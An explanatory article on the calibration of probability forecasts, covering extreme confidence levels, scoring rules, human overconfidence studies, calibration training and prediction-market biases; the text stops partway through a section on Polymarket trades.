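# Are extreme confidence levels more often wrong, and how should forecasts be spread across neighbouring categories?

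## What does it mean for an extreme confidence to be wrong too often?

A probability forecast gives an event a number between 0 and 1, such as 0.8 for rain tomorrow or 0.99 for a rocket reaching orbit. An extreme forecast is one close to 0 or 1, though researchers differ on how close it has to be. Forecasters often turn out to be wrong more than 1% of the time when they state 99%, and more than 0% of the time when they state 100%. The usual remedy is to move some probability from the favoured outcome to the alternatives, but forecasters still have to decide how much to move and, if there are several alternatives, which of them should get it.

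A single outcome cannot show that a probability was wrong, unless the probability was exactly 0 or 1. *A survey on how to assess and improve predicted class probabilities* (Silva Filho, Song and colleagues, 2021) quotes an explanation that the UK Met Office used to publish. If the forecast gives an 80% chance of rain and your garden stays dry, the forecast was not wrong, because it left a 20% chance of a dry day. Over many days with an 80% forecast, though, you would expect rain on about 80% of them. Calibration is this match between stated probabilities and how often the events happen. In symbols, with Y = 1 if the event happens, a forecaster is calibrated when P(Y = 1 | stated probability is p) = p for every p the forecaster uses.

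Calibration alone is easy to achieve. In a town where it rains on 30% of days, anyone can forecast a 30% chance of rain every morning and be perfectly calibrated, but the forecast won't help people decide when to carry an umbrella. Such forecasts lack resolution, the degree to which forecasts separate events that happen from events that do not. Someone who makes extreme forecasts is in effect claiming very high resolution.

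### Reading a calibration curve

Suppose that a forecaster has answered 1,100 yes-or-no questions using only five different probabilities, with these (invented) results:

| Stated probability | Number of forecasts | Events that happened | Observed frequency |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 300 | 15 | 5% |
| 30% | 200 | 74 | 37% |
| 50% | 100 | 50 | 50% |
| 70% | 200 | 126 | 63% |
| 99% | 300 | 285 | 95% |

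A calibration curve, often called a reliability diagram, plots the stated probability on the horizontal axis against the observed frequency on the vertical axis. Perfect calibration puts every point on the diagonal. In this record, the points for 70% and 99% fall below the diagonal and those for 1% and 30% lie above it. As Silva Filho and colleagues remark, the forecaster controls only a point's horizontal position, so it is more useful to describe these points as too far left or right than as too high or low. Four of the five points are too far from the middle. This is overconfidence, meaning that the stated probabilities are further from the uninformed value than the outcomes warrant. The uninformed value is the probability someone would state if they knew only how often such events happen in general, which is 50% in this record. Underconfidence is the opposite, with points too close to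 the middle.

Real forecasters can err in either direction. The same survey reproduces a table of 123 rain forecasts that Hallenbeck published in 1920. Rain followed 8 of the 15 forecasts between 40% and 49% (53%), and the higher probabilities were generally about ten points too low. Only two of the 123 forecasts were at 80% or above, so the table provides almost no evidence about extreme confidence.

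Most forecasters use more than five values, so analysts have to sort the forecasts into bins, and the resulting curve can depend heavily on the bins they choose. Dimitriadis, Gneiting and Jordan (2020), in *Evaluating probabilistic classifiers*, plotted one set of rain forecasts for Niamey, Niger, with nine, ten and eleven equal bins and got three drastically different curves. They recommend an algorithm that chooses the bins automatically, assuming only that the observed frequency never falls as the stated probability rises.

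Wide bins are especially misleading at the top of the scale. Suppose a forecaster makes 100 forecasts at 91% and 100 at 99%, and five in each group are wrong. An analyst who puts all 200 in a single "90% to 100%" bin finds an average stated probability of 95% and an observed frequency of 95%, and concludes that the forecaster is perfectly calibrated. But the 99% forecasts were wrong five times as often as they should have been, and the 91% forecasts were underconfident.

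### Four claims about extreme forecasts

The complaint that extreme confidence is wrong too often can mean at least four different things. The invented record makes two of them true and two false, if "failure" means that the favoured outcome did not happen:

| Claim | Forecasts of 99% | Forecasts of 70% | True of this record? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extreme forecasts fail more often than moderate ones | 5% fail | 37% fail | No |
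| Extreme forecasts fail more often than stated | 5% fail, 1% stated | 37% fail, 30% stated | Yes |
| Extreme forecasts have the larger gap in percentage points | 4 points | 7 points | No |
| Extreme forecasts have the larger gap in odds | 99 to 1 stated, 19 to 1 observed | 2.3 to 1 stated, 1.7 to 1 observed | Yes |

Near-certain forecasts are wrong too often when they fail more often than their stated confidence implies. They would fail more often than moderate forecasts only if the forecaster knew least when sounding most sure, which will not be true of a forecaster with any real resolution. Of 300 forecasts made at 99%, 15 failed where 3 were expected to. But the 70% forecasts also failed more often than stated, with 74 failures where 60 were expected, so the excess at 99% does not show that extreme forecasts are special. Showing that requires comparing the size of the error at 99% with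 its size at 70%, and the result depends on the unit used to measure the error.

The odds of an event are p/(1−p), and the log-odds are their natural logarithm. In log-odds, 50% is 0, 70% is 0.85, 95% is 2.94 and 99% is 4.60. A probability of 0 is at minus infinity and a probability of 1 is at plus infinity, according to an essay on the site Read the Sequences. The same essay compares 0.9999 with 0.99999. These look almost identical as probabilities, but in log-odds they are as far apart as 50% and 91%.

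Measured in log-odds, the 99% forecasts are off by 1.65 and the 70% forecasts by only 0.32. The log-odds that the outcomes support are 2.94/4.60, or 0.64, of the stated log-odds for the 99% forecasts, and 0.63 for the 70% forecasts. This fraction is the calibration slope, the number by which stated log-odds should be multiplied to fit the outcomes. A slope below 1 means overconfidence and a slope above 1 means underconfidence. This forecaster exaggerates by about the same proportion at both levels, which produces a smaller gap in percentage points at 99% than at 70%, but a much larger gap in odds. A large gap in odds at the extremes therefore doesn't prove that the errors there have a separate cause.

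Whether points or odds matter more depends on what is at stake. Suppose an insurer sells £1,000 of cover against failure and sets the premium at the stated failure rate. On a "99%" event, the premium is £10 and the expected payout is £50, a loss of £40 per policy. On a "70%" event, the premium is £300 and the expected payout is £370, a loss of £70. The insurer loses more per policy on the moderate forecasts, but more per £1,000 of premium on the extreme ones (£4,000, compared with £233).

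Statisticians who study very rare outcomes have a reason to prefer ratios to differences. Allen, Koh and colleagues (2025) note in *Tail calibration of probabilistic forecasts* that when the true probability and the forecast probability both shrink towards zero, so does the difference between them, even if the two distributions have very different tails. They therefore divide the actual frequency by the forecast one. They study extreme events such as exceptional rainfall, which forecasters may predict with any degree of confidence, but differences have the same problem for forecasts near 0% or 100%.

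### More than two possible outcomes

Recalibration means changing stated probabilities by a rule, usually one fitted to past forecasts and outcomes. The rule may shrink probabilities, which moves them away from 0 and 1, or extremize them, which moves them closer. On a yes-or-no question, any probability taken from one answer must go to the other, so lowering "yes" from 99% to 95% raises "no" from 1% to 5%.

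In some questions, the possible outcomes are ordered categories, and exactly one of them will happen. For example, next year's inflation might be below 2%, from 2% to 3%, from 3% to 4%, from 4% to 5%, or above 5%. Suppose a forecaster puts 96% on the range from 2% to 3% and 1% on each of the others, but past experience suggests that such a confident forecast should be only 88%. The five probabilities must add up to 100%, so correcting the confidence also spreads the forecast by moving eight percentage points to other ranges. The forecaster still has to choose where to move them, and could raise all four of the other ranges to 3%, or raise the two neighbours to 5% and leave the two distant ranges at 1%.

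Checking only the favoured category does not show whether the other probabilities are right. Resin, Yang and Gneiting (2026), in *Hierarchies of Calibration*, give an example with three categories in which the forecast is always 40%, 30% and 30% and the true frequencies are 40%, 50% and 10%. The forecast is right about its favoured category but wrong about the other two, and the second category is actually the most likely. The strictest standard, which they call auto-calibration, requires that across all the times a forecaster gives the same set of probabilities, every category occurs as often as forecast. This is very hard to check outside yes-or-no questions, because it involves every probability in the set at once. When the categories are ordered, analysts can use a weaker check that turns each boundary into a yes-or-no question, such as "Will inflation be below 2%?" and "Will inflation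 be below 3%?" Each question has its own calibration curve.

### Three scores

Calibration curves need groups of forecasts, but a scoring rule gives each forecast a penalty as soon as the outcome is known. Forecasters can then compare their average penalties. The rule is proper if forecasters get the lowest expected penalty by reporting what they believe. According to *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation* (Waghmare and Ziegel, 2025), Glenn Brier in 1950 was the first to look for a rule that forecasters could not exploit by misreporting their beliefs. His score for a yes-or-no event is (p − y)², where p is the stated probability and y is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Someone who believes the probability is q and states p expects a penalty of q(1−p)² + (1−q)p². The derivative with respect to p is 2(p − q), so the penalty is smallest at p = q. The absolute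 error |p − y| is not proper. Under that rule, someone who believes the probability is 70% expects a penalty of 0.42 for stating 70% but only 0.30 for stating 100%, so the rule would encourage extreme forecasts.

For r categories, write pᵢ for the probability of category i, and let oᵢ be 1 for the category that happens and 0 for the others. Three proper scores are in common use, and lower is better in each:

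- Brier score = Σ (pᵢ − oᵢ)², over all r categories
- Log score = −ln pₖ, where k is the category that happened
- Ranked probability score = [1/(r−1)] × Σ (Pᵢ − Oᵢ)², over i = 1 to r−1, where Pᵢ = p₁ + … + pᵢ and Oᵢ = o₁ + … + oᵢ

The Brier score in this form runs from 0 to 2 and gives twice the value of the yes-or-no version. Published figures follow either convention. Of the two large public forecasting sites, Good Judgment Open uses the Brier score and Metaculus uses the log score. The ranked probability score, which Edward Epstein introduced in 1969, uses running totals of the probabilities to calculate a yes-or-no Brier penalty at each boundary between categories, then averages the penalties. With two categories there is only one boundary, so the score equals the ordinary yes-or-no Brier score. *Pre-game paired-comparison modeling of professional League of Legends map outcomes* (2026)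 uses this reduction for matches that cannot end in a draw.

Applied to the inflation forecast of 1%, 96%, 1%, 1% and 1%, the three formulas give:

| Inflation turns out to be | Brier score | Log score | Ranked probability score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% to 3% (the favourite) | 0.002 | 0.041 | 0.0004 |
| 3% to 4% (a near miss) | 1.902 | 4.605 | 0.235 |
| above 5% (a far miss) | 1.902 | 4.605 | 0.720 |

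The running totals of the forecast are 0.01, 0.97, 0.98 and 0.99. After the near miss, the running totals of the outcome are 0, 0, 1 and 1, so the forecast is badly wrong only at the 3% boundary. After the far miss, the outcome's totals are all 0, so the forecast is badly wrong at three boundaries. The Brier and log scores are the same for both misses. *Performance Metrics for Probabilistic Ordinal Classifiers* (2023) observes that these scores don't depend on the order of the ranges.

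The best way to spread probability over the less likely categories also depends on which score is used. *A Market for Trading Forecasts* (2022) compares three forecasts of a wind farm's output, each with 60% on the middle one of five ranges, which is where the output then falls. One forecast spreads the remaining 40% evenly over the other four ranges, another puts it all on the two neighbours, and the third puts it all on the two ends. The even spread has the best quadratic score (a version of the Brier score), and the other two tie. The forecast that favoured the neighbours has the best ranked probability score, which takes into account how far each range is from the outcome. Wheatcroft (2019), in *Evaluating probabilistic forecasts of football matches*, argues that taking distance into account has no benefit for the purposes for which people score forecasts, and prefers the log score.

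The log score differs sharply from the other scores at the extremes, because −ln p has no upper limit. If a forecaster gives zero probability to a single event that then happens, their average score becomes infinite. Dimitriadis, Gneiting and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Probabilistic Classifiers*, show this happening to real forecasts of solar flares in 2016 and 2017. The Korean Space Weather Agency's forecasts have an infinite mean log score, while those from Trinity College Dublin have a mean log score of 0.587. Yet the Korean forecasts have the better Brier score, 0.184 against 0.193. The paper quotes the economist Reinhard Selten, who thought it unacceptable to treat a mistaken zero as "an unforgivable sin".

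Two analysts can disagree about whether the extremes are the worst part of a forecaster's record simply because their scores measure the gap between stated probability and observed frequency differently. Dimitriadis and his co-authors split a mean score into miscalibration minus discrimination (their word for resolution) plus uncertainty, which depends only on the events. On the yes-or-no Brier score, the miscalibration penalty is the squared gap. In the record of 1,100 invented forecasts, that is 0.0016 for each 99% forecast and 0.0049 for each 70% forecast. On the log score, the 99% forecasts have the larger penalty, 0.041 each compared with 0.011 for each 70% forecast.

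### How many forecasts it takes

All of this assumes that the observed frequencies are known, but they are hard to determine at the extremes. Suppose n independent forecasts have produced no failures. If the true failure rate is f, the chance of this happening is (1−f)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% gives n × ln(1−f) = −3.0. Since ln(1−f) is close to −f when f is small, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about 3/n. Drug-safety specialists use the same "rule of three" when a side effect has not appeared in any trial patient. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* warns that the absence of a side effect does not make the drug free of risk.

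A forecaster needs 29 forecasts without a failure to support "90%" in this way, about 300 to support "99%", and about 3,000 to support "99.9%". The test is harder to pass than these figures suggest, because a forecaster whose 99% is exactly right should expect three failures in 300 forecasts and has only a 5% chance of none. With one failure, the number needed to support "99%" rises to about 475.

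Showing that extreme forecasts are overconfident takes less data than showing that they are justified. Take 100 forecasts of 99%. If the stated probability is right, four or more will fail less than 2% of the time. If the events really happen only 95% of the time, four or more will fail about 74% of the time. A hundred forecasts are usually enough to reveal a failure rate five times the stated one, but they could never establish that 99% was justified.

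Some fields will not reach even these numbers. Grimmer, Knox and Westwood (2024), in *Assessing the Reliability of Probabilistic US Presidential Election Forecasts May Take Decades*, simulated elections in which one candidate's true chance of winning is always 89%, FiveThirtyEight's final figure for Joe Biden in 2020. A perfectly calibrated forecaster, who always states 89%, would need 28 years of elections to have a 95% chance of a better record than a rival who tosses a coin. Against a rival who states 85%, the forecaster would need 2,588 years.

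Counting each state as a separate forecast adds less evidence than the number of states suggests, because polling errors tend to go the same way in many states at once. If N forecasts in each of T elections have errors with variance σ² and correlation ρ within an election, then the variance of the measured accuracy is σ²(1−ρ)/(NT) + σ²ρ/T. Adding states reduces only the first term. With a correlation of 0.5, the 51 contests of one election carry about as much information as two independent ones. The 300 forecasts without a miss needed to support a claim of 99% would also have to concern largely unrelated questions, since forecasts that all depend on the same poll or economic shock can come true for years and then all fail at once.

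## How often are people wrong when they say they are certain or nearly certain?

Psychologists can collect near-certain answers far faster than election analysts can, because the correct answers to general-knowledge questions are already known. Answering a quiz differs from forecasting because the truth already exists, but people who don't know it must still judge how likely they are to be right. Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein reported four experiments of this kind in *Knowing with Certainty*, published in 1977.

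### Certainty in the laboratory

In the first experiment, some people wrote their own answers, some judged whether a single statement was true, and others chose between two answers (for instance, whether absinthe is a liqueur or a precious stone). They also stated the probability that they were right. When they gave a probability of 1.00, they were wrong between 17% and 28% of the time, depending on the format. One sentence in the article gives 20% to 30% as the proportion that were right, but the article's table of results shows that this is a misprint.

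Someone who is 98% sure may well round up to 100%. Odds make it easier to distinguish between very high levels of confidence. In the second experiment, people said which of two causes of death was more common and gave the odds that they were right. They were right on 73% of the answers they gave at 100:1 and 90% of those at 1,000,000:1. If their odds had been calibrated, they would have been right 99% of the time at 100:1 and almost always at 1,000,000:1.

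In the experiments that used odds, accuracy mostly rose with confidence, but far too slowly. Between 100:1 and 1,000,000:1, the stated log-odds rose by 9.2, but the log-odds calculated from the share of correct answers rose by only 1.2.

The other two experiments tested whether people who gave odds such as 1,000,000:1 misunderstood odds or were just being emphatic. When the researchers explained odds before asking the questions, people used extreme odds less often but were still overconfident when they did. Most people were also willing to stake money when the researchers offered bets based on their stated odds. Suppose someone who states 100:1 agrees to win £1 if they are right and pay £100 if they are wrong. The bet is fair if the odds are correct, but if they are right only 73% of the time, they should expect to lose about £26 per bet.

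Knowing about overconfidence helps. In *How Well Do Probability Experts Assess Probabilities?*, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff (1980) gave 500 two-choice questions to 12 untrained people, 15 people they had trained some months earlier, and eight people who had studied how others judge probabilities, including Lichtenstein and Fischhoff. The questions asked which of two places had more people, which of two cities was further from a third, or which of two historical events came first. The table separates answers given with complete certainty from all the others. Its last two columns come from subtracting the certain answers from each group's overall averages.

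| Group | Share of answers at 100% | Right when at 100% | Average confidence in other answers | Right on other answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 22.4% | 85% | 67% | 64% |
| Trained | 9.6% | 96% | 61% | 64% |
| Researchers | 7.7% | 97% | 66% | 73% |

The untrained group was overconfident by 5.7 percentage points overall. Answers given with 100% confidence accounted for 3.4 of those points, although they made up less than a quarter of the total. On all other answers, the group was overconfident by about three points.

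The researchers were underconfident overall. Lichtenstein and Fischhoff think the researchers knew about the usual error and overcorrected for it. Two members of the group never used 100%. The answers the group gave with 100% confidence were still wrong 3% of the time, because nobody can be underconfident at 100%. A person's average bias therefore doesn't tell you whether to believe them when they say they are certain.

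Calibration also depends on how hard the questions are. Lichtenstein and Fischhoff split the questions into an easy half and a hard half before seeing any answers, using the ratio between the two populations, distances or dates being compared. People got 81% of the easy questions right and 58% of the hard ones, but their confidence changed much less than their accuracy did. On the easy half, ten of the 12 untrained people were underconfident. Even answers marked 50%, which are supposed to be pure guesses, were right about 60% of the time. The untrained group would have been best calibrated on a test where they got about 78% of the answers right. Psychologists call this the hard-easy effect. Because of it, the same people can look overconfident or underconfident depending on which questions they are asked.

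### Forecasts of world events

The Good Judgment Project provides much more evidence about real forecasts. University researchers recruited this team of volunteers for a tournament sponsored by IARPA, a research agency that serves the US intelligence services. *Confidence Calibration in a Multiyear Geopolitical Forecasting Competition* (Moore, Swift and colleagues, 2017) analyses 494,552 forecasts that 2,860 people made over three years. They answered 344 questions, such as whether the UN General Assembly would recognise a Palestinian state by the end of September 2011. The paper defines a forecaster's confidence as the probability they gave to the outcome they considered most likely.

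Average confidence was 65.4%, and the favoured outcome happened 63.3% of the time. This gap of 2.1 points is small compared with the nine points found in an earlier review, mostly of studies that did not involve forecasting. Calibration was much worse at the top of the scale. Forecasters said they were 100% certain in 7.8% of their forecasts, and 16% of those were wrong, compared with 10% of forecasts made with 95% confidence.

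This is direct evidence that the most confident forecasts can fail more often than slightly less confident ones. Forecasts of 100% still failed far less often than the average forecast, 16% of the time compared with 37%. Moore and colleagues found that forecasts above 95% were generally no more accurate than those from 86% to 95%, so the problem is not limited to forecasts of exactly 100%.

If every forecast counts equally, the forecasts of 100% account for about 1.2 of the 2.1 points of overconfidence. The other 92% of forecasts would then be overconfident by less than one point on average, so these volunteers were well calibrated except when they said they were certain.

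This result is less secure than it looks, because the roughly 38,600 forecasts of 100% concerned at most 344 questions, an average of more than 110 forecasts per question. One surprising event could make hundreds of these forecasts wrong. Accuracy dropped for forecasts near 100% in all four of the experimental groups compared, but the groups answered the same questions, so a few surprises could have affected all of them.

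Forecasts made with certainty were especially unreliable soon after a question opened. Moore and colleagues compare these forecasters to baseball players "swinging for the fences", who risk a strikeout for the chance of a home run. Confidence and accuracy both rose as a question's closing date approached. Many questions are about whether something will happen by a deadline, and with a week left there is little time for anything to change, so near-certainty can be reasonable then even if it was reckless three months earlier.

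IARPA also chose questions on which near-certain forecasts were more likely to fail. It wanted hard questions, and considered an event too easy to forecast if its chance of happening seemed to be below 10% or above 90%. Suppose someone makes 1,000 forecasts of 99% in ordinary life and ten of them fail, which is perfect calibration. Of these forecasts, 900 concern easy questions and produce two of the failures, while the other 100 concern hard questions and produce eight. In a tournament that asked only the hard questions, 8% of this person's 99% forecasts would fail. The 16% failure rate is therefore a good guide to how far to trust certainty about questions that informed people consider open, but it would be too pessimistic for a claim such as "the UK will still have a parliament next month".

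Forecasters who considered themselves experts on a question were not noticeably better calibrated than those who did not. In the second year, forecasters placed their own expertise in one of five equal bands relative to the others answering the same question. Accurate rankings would have averaged 3, but the actual average was 2.44. Most people were modest about how they compared with the others, although they overestimated the chance that their own forecasts would come true.

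### Political experts

Most of the volunteers in the tournament were not specialists in what they were forecasting. Philip Tetlock, who later helped to lead the Good Judgment Project, had already spent almost 20 years collecting forecasts from professionals such as political scientists, economists and journalists. He published the results in 2005 in *Expert Political Judgment*. According to Collins's summary of the book, which has the same title, each question had three possible outcomes, such as GDP growth below 1.75%, from 1.75% to 3.25%, or above 3.25%. The experts rated how likely each outcome was from 0 to 10.

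According to a review of *Superforecasting*, a later book by Tetlock and Dan Gardner, the study covered 284 experts and 82,361 predictions. About 15% of the events that the experts gave little or no chance did happen, and about 27% of the "sure things" did not. Cato Unbound's *About this Issue* gives the number of predictions as about 28,000, close to a third of 82,361, probably because the larger figure counts each of the three outcomes separately.

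The two failure rates seem to be largely the same mistakes counted twice. An expert who gives one of three outcomes 10 out of 10 must give the other two 0, so when the "certain" outcome doesn't happen, one of the two "impossible" ones does. If certain outcomes fail 27% of the time, each outcome ruled out alongside them should happen about 13.5% of the time on average, which is close to the 15% reported.

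The coarse scale can explain some of these failures, but not most of them. An expert who thought an outcome had a 4% chance had to choose between 0 and 1 out of 10, and might reasonably have chosen 0. But even if every 0 meant a probability just under 5%, and every 10 meant one just over 95%, the failure rates should have been no more than 5%.

Tetlock's study famously compared experts with a chimpanzee throwing darts. A chimpanzee that picked one of the three outcomes at random would be wrong 67% of the time if it called that outcome certain, and 33% of the time if it called it impossible. The experts' 27% and 15% are less than half of these rates, so their extreme forecasts did contain information. Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues write in *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics* that the project as a whole never showed experts to be no better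 than chimpanzees, although the experts had trouble beating simple extrapolation from past frequencies, and specialists struggled to do better than people from other fields.

Moore and colleagues report that the experts in Tetlock's study were overconfident by 12 points on average. The figure was over 20 points for experts making long-term forecasts within their own field and about three points for those making short-term forecasts outside it. Expertise seems to have increased their confidence more than their accuracy. The experts had no rewards for accuracy and little timely feedback, so they are hard to compare directly with the tournament volunteers.

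### Are the extremes worse than the rest of the scale?

All of these studies support the claim that extreme forecasts fail more often than stated. They differ on the other three claims, partly because they allow different comparisons:

| Comparison | Does the more confident group fail more often? | Is its gap in percentage points larger? | Is its gap in odds larger? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Causes of death: answers at 1,000,000:1 and at 100:1 | No (10% and 27%) | No (10 and 26 points) | Yes |
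| Untrained people in 1980: answers at 100% and all others | No (15% and 36%) | Yes (15 and 3 points) | Yes |
| Good Judgment Project: forecasts at 100% and at 95% | Yes (16% and 10%) | Yes (16 and 5 points) | Yes |

Only the Good Judgment Project supports the claim that extreme forecasts fail more often than less extreme ones, and its less extreme forecasts were at 95%. The first experiment from 1977 and Tetlock's study mainly show that people who claim certainty are wrong too often. In Tetlock's study, the gap for sure things was 27 percentage points, while the experts' average overconfidence was 12 points, which suggests that the gap was larger for their extreme forecasts than for their other forecasts.

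The last column needs some care because a probability of 100% means infinite odds, so a single failure makes the gap in odds infinite. A fairer test is to assume that people who say 100% mean 99%. Forecasters in the Good Judgment Project who said 100% would then have claimed odds of 99 to 1. They achieved 5.25 to 1, so the odds they claimed were about 19 times the odds they achieved. When they said 95%, they claimed 19 to 1 and achieved 9 to 1, a ratio of about two.

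The calibration slopes show that these real people exaggerate more as they approach certainty, whereas the invented forecaster's slope was almost the same at 70% and at 99%. In the Good Judgment Project, the slope is 0.75 for forecasts of 95% but only 0.36 for forecasts of 100%, even when 100% is treated as 99%. For the untrained people in 1980, it is about 0.8 for the less certain answers and 0.38 for the certain ones. For the causes of death, it falls from 0.22 at 100:1 to 0.16 at 1,000,000:1.

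In all of these rough calculations from published averages, people exaggerate proportionally more when they are most confident. A rule that multiplies every forecaster's log-odds by the same number would therefore correct too little at the top of the scale or too much in the middle. This pattern doesn't show that certainty has a special psychological cause, since random noise can also distort people's judgments most at the ends of the scale.

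### People who are well calibrated, or too cautious

Weather forecasters are the standard example of good calibration, and researchers usually cite Allan Murphy and Robert Winkler (1977). Moore and colleagues report that those meteorologists' next-day rain forecasts had an average Brier score of 0.13. The tournament volunteers scored 0.14 in the last week of a question and 0.10 on its last day, which Moore and colleagues take as a sign of impressively good calibration.

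A Brier score is weak evidence of calibration, though, because it also depends on resolution and on how uncertain the events were. Someone who forecasts only 0% or 100% and is right 87% of the time will score 0.13 on the yes-or-no version, despite being badly overconfident. The comparison also holds only if both groups were scored with the same version. Even a good average over all forecasts can't show how often it stayed dry after a forecast of 100%.

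Gideon Keren (1987) asked bridge players for the probability that a contract (a promise to win a certain number of tricks) would succeed. Expert players were well calibrated and amateurs were overconfident. Moore and colleagues therefore correctly cite the study when they list groups affected by overconfidence, and Kelly and Mandel (2024), in *The effect of calibration training on the calibration of intelligence analysts' judgments*, correctly cite it for the excellent calibration of experienced players.

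Meteorologists and bridge players find out quickly and clearly whether they were right, and Kelly and Mandel mention racetrack bettors as a third group with prompt feedback and excellent calibration. Feedback may explain these groups' calibration, and Moore and colleagues strongly suspect that it helped their tournament volunteers as well. But they also found that calibration was good from the start, and that people with two or three years in the tournament were no better calibrated than people with one. If feedback were the main cause, you would expect calibration to improve with experience. Tournament questions were open for 114 days on average, so feedback may have come too slowly to make a visible difference.

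Professional intelligence analysts can have the opposite problem, underconfidence. David Mandel and Alan Barnes reported it in intelligence forecasts in 2014 and again in 2018. Kelly and Mandel say this work covered over 2,000 forecasts, and that related research found the most underconfidence where analysts were likely to face the strongest pressure to account for their judgments. An analyst who is wrong after saying 75% is easier to forgive than one who is wrong after saying 99%. However, an early study of US analysts found a small but consistent bias towards overconfidence in their forecasts of military events.

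Underconfidence can also do harm, because a decision-maker who hears 75% when the evidence justifies 95% may prepare for the wrong outcome or delay acting. Even analysts who are underconfident on average can be wrong when they claim certainty. The researchers in the 1980 quiz were underconfident by almost seven points on average, but 3% of the answers they were certain about were wrong.

### Does calibration training help?

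Training reduced misplaced certainty in the laboratory. The trained people in the 1980 quiz had completed either three or 11 sessions of 200 questions each, with personal feedback on their calibration. They said they were 100% certain less than half as often as untrained people, and when they did, they were wrong 4% of the time, compared with 15% for untrained people. Lichtenstein and Fischhoff cautioned that the trained group's good calibration may have been partly luck, because the quiz was close to the difficulty that suited the group best. The group was best suited to a test on which it would get about 63% right, and it got 67% right on this one.

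The Good Judgment Project provides a stronger test because the researchers randomly assigned forecasters to work alone or in online teams of about 15, with or without an hour of training. The training encouraged forecasters to ask how often similar events had happened, average different opinions, and use statistical models where possible. It also warned them about overconfidence and excessive caution.

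| Group | Average confidence | Favoured outcome happened | Overconfidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alone, untrained | 64.9% | 60.7% | 4.3 points |
| Alone, trained | 63.5% | 61.5% | 2.0 points |
| Team, untrained | 65.8% | 62.9% | 2.8 points |
| Team, trained | 64.3% | 63.6% | 0.7 points |

An hour of training roughly halved the overconfidence of people working alone, and the benefit lasted the whole forecasting year. About two-thirds of the improvement came from lower confidence and the rest from better accuracy. Working in teams made people slightly more confident but raised their accuracy by more. Earlier research had suggested that groups often make overconfidence worse. Moore and colleagues suggest that these teams avoided the problem because their members had no social reasons to agree with each other and the teams existed only to make accurate forecasts.

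Neither training nor teamwork prevented accuracy from dropping at confidence levels near 100%. The drop appeared in all four groups, including the trained teams, whose average overconfidence was less than one point. The data exclude the project's most accurate forecasters, known as superforecasters, so these results describe ordinary volunteers. They also cover only individual forecasts. The project's statisticians often found it useful to make its combined forecasts more extreme.

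Since training works partly by lowering people's confidence, it could harm those who are already too cautious. Kelly and Mandel tested this possibility, partly by accident, when they put 70 Canadian intelligence analysts through a commercial course that takes three or four hours. The course teaches two main techniques. In the first, you imagine that you can win $1,000 either by betting that your answer is right or by spinning a wheel whose chance of winning equals your stated confidence. If you would rather spin the wheel, your confidence is too high, and you lower it until you have no preference. If you would rather bet on your answer, you raise it. In the second, you assume that your answer is wrong, think of reasons why, and adjust your estimate.

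Before and after the course, the analysts answered 20 true-or-false questions comparing the populations of large cities. They also gave 20 ranges, each of which they were 90% sure contained a particular city's population. The researchers expected them to be overconfident before training, because nobody would blame them for wrong answers about city populations. They were overconfident on the ranges, only about 56% of which contained the true figure, averaged over the two rounds. But they were underconfident on the true-or-false questions before training. Fear of blame can't easily explain this underconfidence. The ease of the questions doesn't seem to fully explain it either, because the analysts got 80% right before training, which is close to the level at which the untrained people in 1980 would have been best calibrated.

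The course made the analysts less confident on both tasks. Their ranges became much better calibrated, but they became even more underconfident on the true-or-false questions. The analysts who improved most on one task were no more likely to improve on the other. If the course had taught people to recognise how much they knew, it should have raised their confidence where it was too low. Kelly and Mandel conclude that the course mainly taught the analysts to be less sure. The study had no untrained comparison group, so practice may account for some of the change, but practice alone would not obviously make people worse at one of the tasks.

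The teaching materials may be partly responsible. Participants are told several times that they are probably overconfident, and the feedback tables have two grades of overconfidence but only one of underconfidence. Encouraging people to think of reasons why they are wrong also lowers their confidence, whether or not it was too high. The authors think such a course can still help an organisation that already knows its experts are overconfident. For the underconfident forecasters that Mandel and Barnes described, it could make them more underconfident.

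## Do prediction markets and computer models make the same error?

Prediction markets usually make the opposite error from overconfident people. Their prices tend to be too close to 50%, so outcomes that look nearly certain happen slightly more often than the prices imply. Weather markets in their last few hours are an exception. Computer models don't all err in the same direction. A group of influenza models was badly overconfident about extreme outcomes, while language models have been overconfident in some tests and underconfident in others.

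### Reading a price as a probability

On a prediction market, people trade contracts that pay $1 if an event happens and nothing if it doesn't. The two largest markets are Kalshi, a regulated US exchange, and Polymarket, which runs on a blockchain. News reports often treat a price of 62 cents as a 62% chance. If prices are calibrated, buyers should break even on average before fees.

The best-known departure from this is the favourite-longshot bias, in which unlikely outcomes (longshots) cost too much and likely ones (favourites) cost too little. Research on it in betting markets goes back to 1949, according to *Fair Odds for Noisy Probabilities* (2018). If contracts priced at 10 cents pay out 5% of the time and contracts priced at 90 cents pay out 95% of the time, the prices are underconfident, with a calibration slope of 1.34. Both prices are wrong by five percentage points, but buying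 the longshots loses 50% on average, while buying the favourites gains only 5.6%. Studies that measure the bias by returns therefore make the errors on longshots look much larger than the errors on favourites.

This bias can appear even if nobody misjudges a probability, because prices need not equal the traders' average belief. Le (2026) cites this 2006 result by Charles Manski in *Decomposing Crowd Wisdom*. For example, suppose 100 traders each stake $1 on whichever side they think is underpriced. Ninety think an event has a 98% chance of happening, and ten think it has a 60% chance. At a price of 90 cents, the ninety can buy 100 contracts that pay if the event happens. The other ten can buy 100 contracts that pay if it doesn't, at 10 cents each, so the market balances. The price implies a 90% chance, but the average belief is 94.2%. If the average belief is correct, the favourite is about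 four cents too cheap and the longshot about four cents too expensive.

The delay before a contract pays out has a similar effect. If savings earn 4% a year, a contract that is certain to pay $1 in a year is worth about 96 cents today. Since the two sides of a bet together cost about $1, the opposite contract sells for about 4 cents even though it cannot win. Some buyers may also accept a poor price because they enjoy a small chance of a large win.

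### Longshots and favourites on Polymarket

*The Favorite–Longshot Bias in Prediction Markets* (Cardozo and Rivero-Wildemauwe, 2026) analysed 588 million Polymarket trades made between November 2022 and March 2026. It compared the price of each purchase with what the contract paid, assuming every buyer held it until it settled. Purchases below 10 cents lost 19.3 cents per dollar, and purchases at 90 cents or more earned 0.83 cents per dollar. This is the usual favourite–longshot bias, but the longshot figure is very uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval from a loss of 47 cents to a gain of 8 cents.

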